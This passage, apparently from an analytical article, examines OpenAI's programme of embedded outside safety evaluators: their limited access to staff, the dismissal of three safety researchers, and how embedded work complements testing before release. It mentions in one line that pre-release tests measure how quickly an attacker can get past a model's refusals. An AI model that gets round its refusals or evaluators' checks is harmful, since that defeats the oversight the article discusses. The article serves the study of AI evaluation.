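Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, made the same criticism of the whole programme in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Von Arx said that the assessors had very narrow access, that only two of the four organisations seemed to be really allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

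Von Arx wants wider contact with employees because they "help you find your blind spots". Evaluators can request only documents they know or suspect exist. A conversation with someone who runs the system every day may reveal a weakness nobody has written down.

OpenAI told NPR that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen because they are important for checking particular safety claims. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list.

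Both sides are describing the programme accurately. Raw reasoning, training records and unreleased models are far more than most outside testers have ever received. But Altman promised access like an employee's, and the programme falls short of that because employees do not normally need permission to talk to most colleagues. Mowshowitz, who welcomed the agreements and praised the choice of partners, reached the same conclusion. He noticed that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its weaker commitments under the White House Accord, without mentioning what Altman had said on 12 September.

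OpenAI calls this a first phase and intends to give Transluce broader access in early 2027, so it could still keep the promise. Until then, it would be more accurate to call these assessments on-site projects with a defined scope.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Evaluators who rely on employees for information also need those employees to feel free to talk. On 9 October, less than a month after Altman's pledge, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust".

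OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. They disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026). Korbak said that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR and that talking to METR was his job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

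Outsiders cannot settle this without seeing the messages and the investigation's findings. Both accounts could be partly right. A company needs rules about sensitive information, especially when it works with outsiders, and the researchers may have broken one. The dismissals could still make other employees more cautious with evaluators, whatever OpenAI intended.

Charnock and colleagues warn that employees may censor themselves when evaluators are present, or move sensitive discussions to places evaluators cannot see. An OpenAI employee who is not on Apollo's approved list now has a reason to hesitate before contacting its team. OpenAI could reduce that hesitation by telling staff in writing what they may discuss with an embedded evaluator without asking first.

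### An addition to testing before release

Embedded assessments do not replace testing before release, because the two are used to study different questions. OpenAI's first pilots focus on alignment and on safeguards during training and internal use. None of them is designed to show whether the public version of a model would help a novice grow a virus, or how quickly an attacker could get past its refusals. To find that out, testers need something close to the finished product, with its filters in place. Charnock and colleagues leave such tests out of their proposal because the tests usually require no embedded access, but say they "remain important".

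The two kinds of work can also support each other. When METR tested GPT-5, it had to trust most of OpenAI's answers about the model's training. An embedded evaluator could check some of those answers against training records, which would make the later test's results easier to interpret.

Finding enough people is difficult. Charnock and colleagues expect that evaluators may have to move staff from pre-release testing to embedded work. Based on staff estimates from January 2026, Apollo's four-month team of six at OpenAI would be 30% to 40% of Apollo's staff. METR has placed six people at Anthropic while also starting work at OpenAI. Both may have hired since January, but new evaluators take time to train.

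If private evaluators move inside the companies, the government institutes and specialists such as SecureBio will probably do more of the testing before release. UK AISI is probably the best equipped of these, but it can lose its early access, as it did that autumn.
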